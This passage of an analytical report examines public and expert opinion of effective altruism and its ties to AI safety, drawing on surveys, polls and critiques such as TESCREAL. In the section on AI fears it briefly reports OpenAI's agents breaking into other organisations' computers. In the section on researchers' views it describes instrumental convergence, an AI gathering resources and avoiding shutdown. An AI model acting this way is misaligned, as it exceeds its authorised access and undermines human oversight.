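3. The researchers read the explanations and applied two standards. An answer met the stringent one if it clearly showed that the person had come across the movement, for example by mentioning Peter Singer or the use of evidence to choose charities. A vaguer answer that was probably based on real knowledge met only the permissive standard.

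The name makes awareness harder to measure, because people can work out a decent definition from the words "effective" and "altruism". Some respondents admitted to doing so, and others may have looked the term up. The list also included "gastronomic realism", an obscure term from philosophy. Only 2.8% of the whole sample said they knew it, compared with 10.4% of those who passed the stringent test for effective altruism, which suggests that even the stringent estimate is a bit too high.

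Rethink Priorities has since run two waves of a larger project called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* covers the first, and Rethink Priorities published the second wave's results in 2025. In both waves, 8% of adults said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

| | April 2022 | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 6,130 | 4,890 | about 5,600 |
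| Said they had heard of effective altruism | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Passed the permissive test | 6.7% | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Passed the stringent test | 2.6% | under 1% | under 1% |

The surveys in this table may have reached different kinds of people, so the drop after 2022 doesn't show that most people forgot about the movement. One sign of this is that the number who merely claimed to know the term also fell by a third. The first survey recruited from Prolific, a website whose users sign up to take part in studies. Between 2024 and 2025, when the method stayed the same, awareness didn't reliably change.

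Pollsters who don't check whether people can explain effective altruism report much higher familiarity with it. After FTX collapsed, YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, based on a survey of 1,000 people. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* that this was "exceptionally unlikely to be true". YouGov's figure was close to the 19% who had claimed to know the term in 2022, most of whom couldn't explain it.

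Few people have heard of the movement's organisations or leading figures either. In 2025, 6% of adults said they had heard of GiveWell and 4% of Open Philanthropy, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation. Only 1–2% said they had heard of William MacAskill or Nick Bostrom, about the same as for a person the researchers had invented. Even these figures may be too high, since the survey mostly didn't check whether people knew the names they claimed to recognise. In 2024 the best-known of the movement's charities was The Humane League, but the researchers agreed with a commenter that people had probably confused it with the Humane Society.

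Awareness of effective altruism was highest among men, people aged 25 to 45, and those with more education or income. Rethink Priorities' work at elite American universities suggests that more than 10% of students there may know of the movement. So a politician or journalist could easily meet many people with strong opinions about it and overestimate how many voters have any.

### What those who know it think

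In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of the people who knew the movement felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative, depending on how the researchers tested awareness. The rest were neutral.

These percentages are based on very few people. The researchers gave exact counts for 2024 in a reply to a commenter: 39 respondents passed the stringent test and another 34 passed only the permissive one. If the same proportions held among the 5,600 respondents in 2025, about 45 passed the stringent test and about 85 passed at least the permissive one. The negative opinions would then have come from 10 to 25 respondents.

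A result of 70% among 85 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and a result of 65% among 45 people has a margin of about 14 points. The true margins are wider because the researchers weighted the answers to match the population. It's therefore fairly likely that most people who know the movement like it, but the sample is too small to show how large that majority is, and far too small to compare Democrats with Republicans.

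It can't reliably show a trend either. Among those who passed the stringent test, 51% were positive and 38% were negative in 2024. The positive share rose to at least 65% within a year, but each survey had only about 40 such people, so a gap of up to 20 points could easily be chance. Rethink Priorities doesn't treat the rise as a real change.

### The effect of FTX

Far more people have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried than of effective altruism, the movement he supported. In 2025, about 20% of adults said they knew his name and 16% said they knew the name FTX.

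People who had heard of FTX thought less of effective altruism. Among respondents who passed the stringent test, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't. If knowing about FTX were unrelated to opinions of the movement, a difference this large would turn up in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

This doesn't prove that FTX lowered anyone's opinion. People who know about a failed cryptocurrency exchange probably follow business and technology news, so they may also have read about Sam Altman's firing or other criticism of the movement. They may differ from other people in age, income or politics too. People who already disliked effective altruism might be more likely to remember an embarrassing donor.

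The 2024 survey has better evidence, though from even fewer people. Nine respondents mentioned FTX when explaining what effective altruism was, and all nine viewed the movement negatively. They made up more than half of the respondents who knew of the movement and disliked it. Leaving them out would cut the negative share in the stringent group from 38% to about 20%.

But this is partly due to the method. Mentioning FTX was enough to pass the stringent test, so the test was especially likely to pick out people who knew the movement from the scandal. Some of them may never have had a higher opinion of it. The fall in members' satisfaction after the collapse is much stronger evidence that FTX changed people's minds, because Rethink Priorities was surveying people who had liked the movement before.

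An experiment could show whether knowing about Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism changes the public's opinion of it. Researchers would tell a random half of a large sample about those ties, then ask everyone in the sample what they thought of effective altruism.

FTX may matter less as people forget it. The share of people who had heard of it fell by three percentage points between the two Pulse surveys, though the Netflix drama of November 2026 has presumably reminded some who had forgotten.

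### What people think when they read a description

Everyone else in the Pulse surveys read a short description of effective altruism at the end. It said that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways to do good, gave the example of comparing how much charities achieve per dollar, and named global poverty, factory farming and risks such as AI as the main causes. Thousands of people answered this question, so the results are much more reliable.

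| | Positive in 2024 | Positive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All who hadn't heard of it | 64% | 57% |
| Democrats | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |

Only 7% of people felt negative in 2025, and 36% were neutral. Ten percent of Republicans were negative, compared with 4% of Democrats. Positive opinions fell in almost every group between the two surveys, and fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Rethink Priorities calls the overall change small. The change came more than a year before the administration's campaign, so the campaign can't have caused it. The second survey took place while the new Trump administration was cutting foreign aid, which may have made helping poor countries more partisan, but nobody has tested this.

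The description was also favorable. It is hard to object to finding the best ways of doing good, and the description didn't mention billionaires, Bankman-Fried or concern for people who will live far in the future. A critic could write an equally accurate description that most people would dislike.

People also liked the idea of effective altruism more than what it recommends in practice. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 survey, found that most adults rejected the view that it is possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10% of their income to people in poor countries. About 69% would rather support donations to cancer research than to global health. Only 2% of donors said they had used a recognised charity evaluator, the easiest way to act on the description they had mostly approved of.

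### Have the attacks changed anything?

Nobody seems to have published a survey that could answer this. It would have to be a survey taken after September 2026 that repeats an earlier question about effective altruism. The latest reported wave of Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey ended in April 2025.

The closest evidence is a claim in Singer's newsletter, which cites The Economist's report of October 1 as showing that the movement has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. Singer doesn't give the question, sample size or pollster. The claim fits what Rethink Priorities had already found, but it can't show whether the attacks made any difference. Singer also contrasts this support with Trump's very poor approval rating. The comparison isn't fair, because nearly every American has an opinion about Trump, while many people familiar with a movement's ideas looked into it because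 they found it appealing.

Public awareness of effective altruism has probably gone up. The president's officials attacked the movement by name, the New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". But Robinson mostly hears from people who contact the movement, so he is poorly placed to judge what everyone else thinks.

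If awareness did rise, the next poll could be misleading. Suppose 2% of adults knew of the movement before September, and 70% of them liked it. Then another 4% hear of it from hostile posts, and 30% of them like it. Support among those who know of the movement would fall from 70% to about 43%, even though nobody had changed their mind, while supporters would rise from 1.4% to 2.6% of all adults. A useful poll would therefore need to report supporters as a share of all adults and ask where people first heard of the movement.

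### Far more people worry about AI

Awareness of AI has grown much faster. Americans are now almost twice as likely to say they have heard a lot about it as they were in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026).

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans said AI is bad for society and 42% said it is good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. While 17% called it extremely bad, only 2% called it extremely good. But people were evenly split on whether AI is good for them personally.

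The poll also asked how likely AI was to cause various kinds of harm. These are the shares who saw a high risk:

| Possible harm | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A Politico poll found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. That is nearly twice the last figure in the table, but the polls don't conflict, because Politico's figure includes people who see only a moderate risk.

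A single poll can't show that feeling against AI has grown since the administration began its campaign, though Forlini cites the Politico poll as a sign of this. Her article also came out only nine days after Trump's first posts. Worry about AI was rising well before then. Rethink Priorities found more of it in 2024 than in 2023, and the public already preferred oversight, regulation or even a pause to speeding AI up. Still, 60% of people said they worried little about AI day to day. The public also rated AI risk as a less important cause than cancer or mental health, so people who fear a technology don't necessarily want to give money to control it.

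### Does the movement's reputation affect what people think of AI?

If only about 2% of adults know what effective altruism is, their opinion of it can hardly explain why 33% see a high risk of extinction or why 57% think AI is bad for society. Even if awareness has tripled since 2025, most people who worry about AI have never heard of the movement.

The movement could still have influenced people without their knowing. It helped fund researchers, journalists and campaigners who warn about AI. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post spread widely, had signed the 10% Pledge, and someone who saw his post might have started to worry about extinction without learning anything about effective altruism. This indirect influence is closer to what David Sacks alleges, and surveys of the movement's reputation can't rule it out.

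People's fears suggest that this influence has limits. Extinction, the danger most closely associated with the movement, came last of the five. Many more people worried about jobs and inequality, which the movement's AI work has mostly left to others. Hacking came first a few weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and that news could alarm people without any influence from the movement. Of the five fears, the movement is probably most responsible for the fear of extinction.

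The administration's campaign may have affected opinion about AI more than opinion about effective altruism. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats gave AI risk about the same importance. In the October 2026 poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap might already have existed in 2024. But Trump had spent the month before the poll calling such warnings a hoax, and his supporters were the most likely to believe him.

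## What do people who work on AI think of it?

Most of the public has never heard of effective altruism, but people who work on AI have argued about it for years. Scholars who study the harm AI already does tend to see the movement as a well-funded rival. Many machine-learning researchers take extreme risks seriously but have no connection to the movement. Of these groups, AI safety workers owe the most to effective altruism, though many now prefer not to use its name.

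### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru is probably the movement's best-known critic among computer scientists. She lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models, and later founded the research institute DAIR. A month after FTX failed, she wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that the movement was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

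In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven sets of ideas that they think belong together. The last four letters stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The others are less familiar:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind, for example by living indefinitely.
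- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and create new kinds of minds very different from ours.
- **Singularitarianism:** people will build an intelligence greater than their own fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** in its modern form, nearly the same as extropianism.

Gebru and Torres wanted to explain why companies are trying to build AGI at all, a goal for which, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* notes, Sam Altman has named a price of $7 trillion. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes how they combined the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and connections, and histories of eugenics. Their argument runs roughly like this:

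1. Twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, developed transhumanism. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word in 1957.
2. The other six sets of ideas have close links to transhumanism, and many of the same people appear in several of the groups.
3. The eugenicists' prejudices survive in these groups, especially in their preoccupation with IQ.
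4. Billionaires who share the ideas pay for the race to build AGI, which is therefore a continuation of the eugenic project.

The groups are linked. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky are both transhumanists, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. The third step relies on evidence like Bostrom's racist email of 1996. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

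The argument that this ancestry reveals effective altruists' motives is much weaker. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) points out that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so a historical link to it isn't distinctive. Ronald Fisher, who developed the theory of randomised experiments, was a committed eugenicist, but that doesn't make a randomised trial of malaria nets a eugenic project. Effective altruism also has other intellectual sources, notably Peter Singer's essay on famine.

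The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He has a point, since computer scientists were already trying to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s. Torres answered that the concept is new, that scholars increasingly use it, and that it is reasonable to be upset about a dangerous and powerful movement.

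The most detailed reply is *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to the movement. Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL concept can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything but both believe in elections.

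Torres calls the disagreements a family dispute, but people can argue from shared premises without all holding the same beliefs. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or colonise space. Brennan thinks Torres regularly ignores this.

They also disagree about thought experiments. Torres is alarmed by Bostrom's argument that tiny cuts in extinction risk could outweigh the certain deaths of many people. Brennan replies that philosophers have always discussed repugnant cases like this one, and that effective altruists generally stop well before acting on them, although Sam Bankman-Fried is an exception.

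The best argument in Gebru and Torres's paper is about testing, and it doesn't depend on what they say about eugenics. Engineers normally test a product against the job it is meant to do. A system meant to do anything has no defined job, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build narrow, well-defined systems instead. AI safety researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a model will behave in the real world as it did in a test, but most of them try to improve the tests.

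### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Many scholars of AI's present harms complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. They were especially angry about two open letters in 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other, from the Center for AI Safety, warning of extinction. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how critics accused some signatories of trying to shut out competitors. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the second letter "openly regulatory interference".

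Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share classified as AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

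Some of this contrast comes from the method. Each paper went into a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost never have counted as safety. The model also used only titles and abstracts. Another of Silva's results is harder to attribute to the method. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a matter of safety, even though a biased medical algorithm can be unsafe for patients.

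Silva found the same gap in the AI companies' safety frameworks. Most require a company to act if its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if the model treats Black users worse when they apply for jobs or housing. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

None of this proves that one kind of research displaced the other. The number of papers at these conferences nearly tripled in five years, so safety research could grow a great deal without ethics research shrinking. The best test of the complaint is a set of experiments on more than 10,000 members of the public in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich. Reading about existential risk made people worry more about it, but didn't make them worry less about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more than existential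 risk did.

That result doesn't show how funders and officials divide their limited budgets and time. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety field, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work inspired by AGI receives far more money than work on everyday harms. But if AI safety hadn't existed, donors who care about extinction probably wouldn't have spent that money on AI ethics, and might have spent it on pandemics or malaria.

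### A closed community of knowledge

Ahmed and her co-authors wrote the main sociological study of the field, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where it does this: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

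They give the example of a computer science student who joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. After reading the group's online forums, she decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each stage, people who already share the same concerns decide what she reads and which jobs look worthwhile. Agreement within the group is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though her beliefs may still be right.

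In 2022 FTX's Future Fund, an effective altruist funder, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It was a real attempt to hear from sceptics, though the fund chose which questions they would answer.

Ahmed has since begun interviewing people in the field, according to UC Santa Cruz (2025). She also worries that media coverage could make readers think the views of people in AI safety represent those of AI experts in general. She estimates that in recent years about a fifth of the people on Time magazine's list of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety.

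Insiders worry about expertise too. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with effective altruists and others working on tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. One interviewee said that finance people had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had dropped out of school, "so, everybody is self-taught". The interviewee thought they had largely made up for this. The paper focuses more on how the movement's rankings let newcomers challenge established experts about what counts as a neglected problem than on whether the newcomers had made up for their lack of training.

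Transformer, a publication close to the field, makes a related criticism in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who worked outside universities avoided academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. In AI control, for example, Redwood Research could pursue an unfashionable idea quickly, but much of the work appeared in blog posts that no journal had reviewed.

The field's critics are also fairly insular. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, so a few people changing jobs could nearly cut them off from each other.

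Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics study some of the same problems under different names. Interpretability researchers in safety and transparency researchers in ethics both want to know why a model produced an answer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests joint doctoral programmes and shared teams that attack models to find their flaws.

The description of AI safety as a closed community is also getting out of date. By 2026, fewer than one in six safety papers at the big conferences was linked to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Ahmed's description probably fits the people who set the field's early agenda much better than it fits most of those who now publish in it.

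### What machine-learning researchers think of the risk

AI researchers with no stake in effective altruism are more worried about AI than the movement's opponents suggest. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for most wordings. About 70% wanted AI safety research to get more priority.

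These researchers didn't sound like effective altruists in the survey, though. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and more of them were seriously concerned about misinformation than about losing control of AI.

Only about 15% of those invited to take the survey replied, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts, which chose the questions, has received money from the movement's donors. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a lot, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. But the nearly 3,000 conference authors who responded can't all be effective altruists, since the whole movement had at most about 10,000 members in 2019, most of them outside AI research.

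Some of the most senior people in the field share effective altruists' concern about AI without belonging to the movement. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said that AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes the remark as an example of what is wrong with the field's priorities.

Others reject the movement's account of the risk, for different reasons:

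- Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, argued in 2023 that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which humans got from evolution. He also thought language models were a long way from human abilities. AI agents' performance in 2026 has weakened his second point but not his first.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, which will take decades to change society because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.
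- Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as much as the internet did, as Brennan explained to Religion News Service. Someone who believes that has little reason to fear extinction.

LeCun's point about evolution is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI would want power for its own sake. Most safety researchers have a different worry, called instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal would have some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21% had heard of the idea. Those least worried about AI were also the least familiar with such concepts. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or just that worried people read more about them.

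People can dislike effective altruism without doubting the risk from AI. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but the same year he called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement".

The hostility got worse in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. The same day, Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and posted a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. The suspect's parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and Religion News Service reports no link between him and any effective altruist organisation.

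### Why safety workers avoid the name

No good survey seems to show how many AI safety workers still consider themselves effective altruists. The movement's own survey can't show this, because it mostly reaches people who accept the label. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill quotes a list of 13 influential people in AI who are at least "EA-adjacent", including Beth Barnes of METR and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. But everyone on the list qualified partly by having written on the movement's forum, and some of them might object to being included.

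People close to AI safety are confident that the name "effective altruism" is disappearing from the field, and changes at organisations support this view. AI safety groups have often replaced effective altruism groups on university campuses, and 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AI. But some effective altruism clubs have come back. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived group at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members are mainly interested in AI.

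Reardon thinks the AI safety field had begun to drop the effective altruism label before FTX collapsed, so embarrassment over FTX probably isn't the only reason. A small student movement could ask its members to give away a tenth of their income and stop eating meat, but a field with billions of dollars to spend needs accountants, lawyers and security engineers, and most of them don't want to adopt a new moral philosophy as part of the job.

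The field also needs allies. A conservative senator may support testing AI models but want nothing to do with a movement that the Trump administration attacks by name. Scholars of AI ethics may agree with safety groups about regulating companies but distrust anyone linked to Bostrom. A safety group gains little by explaining its philosophical origins to these audiences.

Some people who work on AI safety never called themselves effective altruists. Much of the field's recent growth came after ChatGPT, and a researcher who joined because of the news may know no more about Peter Singer than any other engineer does. Nobody has counted such people separately from those who keep quiet about a past connection to the movement.

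### Has AI taken over the movement?

As the AI safety field moves away from effective altruism, people inside the movement are arguing about what should remain of it. MacAskill says many people in AI safety have told him that effective altruism is a "legacy movement" that has done its job and can fade away. Others want it to return its focus to global health and animal welfare.

MacAskill wants neither. He thinks the movement should take on the wider task of helping society through the arrival of AGI, including problems that AI safety mostly leaves out. His examples include:

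- people using AI to seize power in a coup
- AI that is extremely good at persuasion
- what character AI systems should have, and whether they can suffer
- who gets to control resources in space.

He suggests that such subjects should make up at least 30% of the movement's teaching and about half of its online debate. About 15% of its members would work mainly on them at first, and 30% or more would later. The subjects have few training programmes and hardly any jobs, so he expects most people to wait before switching. He compares the subjects with work on AI takeover in about 2014.

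MacAskill's case depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Someone who thinks it very likely should work on preventing it, because who controls space won't matter if humans have lost control to AI. MacAskill accepts this, but says that several people who worry more about takeover than he does agree with him to some degree.

Members who work on other causes have a different complaint. One commenter on Reardon's essay describes how Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works, has changed. Its predecessor paid for dozens of doctoral students in different fields to study how to do the most good, and brought them together in Oxford for a month. Forethought now studies the transition to superintelligent AI. The commenter argues that if the movement has settled on AI as its answer, people who doubt that answer have little reason to stay, and they are the ones most likely to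 notice if it is wrong.

The commenter also wrote that money for other causes had dried up, but conceded this was overstated after someone listed growing funds for health, animals and climate. The reply also cited a jobs website with 148 new vacancies in four days, only 10 of them listed under AI safety. Other causes still have money and jobs, but someone who goes to a conference may find that almost everyone wants to talk about AI.

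Reardon hopes for a revival. He thinks organisations that stop discussing what a good future looks like will forget why they wanted influence. He is starting a project to rebuild local communities. He would measure success by whether younger people surpass MacAskill and the rest of the original Oxford group. One commenter doubts that anyone can recreate a community that grew out of particular people and circumstances. Another says half the potential audience thinks AI is the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is hype, which makes it hard to run an event for both.

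### Has the association helped or harmed AI safety?

Effective altruism's help to AI safety is well documented. Donors inspired by the movement still provide most of the field's philanthropic money, and many people in the field say the movement's groups and conferences were among the main influences on their careers. Horizon's fellowships, which started with the movement's money, placed people who understood AI in congressional offices.

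The harm is harder to document, especially in hiring. Some good researchers have surely stayed away because they found the movement strange or disliked its donors, but nobody has counted them. The clearest financial harm came from FTX, but safety groups lost that money because of one donor's fraud and would have lost it whatever they called themselves.

The evidence about access to government is better. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute, partly because of his ties to effective altruism. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the government appointed him anyway the following month. Two years later, Trump's officials used the effective altruism label to attack Anthropic, but their dispute with the company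 was about military uses of its models, and they would probably have attacked it even without the label.

The association may also have led to lost votes or meetings that nobody recorded. For example, opponents of California's SB 1047 often brought up its sponsors' links to the movement. Governor Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message, that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

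MacAskill thinks the movement's "PR mentality" after FTX made things worse, because it left its public debates lifeless without making the movement any more popular. He may underestimate how bad its image would otherwise have become, but he is right that the effort brought little visible benefit.

Effective altruism helped AI safety mostly in the early years, when hardly anyone else would fund the work, and the association has become more politically damaging recently. A new safety organisation with other sources of money therefore has good reason not to adopt the label. Denying an existing connection is riskier, because grants and old forum posts are public and opponents have begun to map these connections. A researcher who says that an effective altruist fund paid for their first year, but that they don't consider themselves a member, will probably be harmed less than one who is caught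 hiding the grant.
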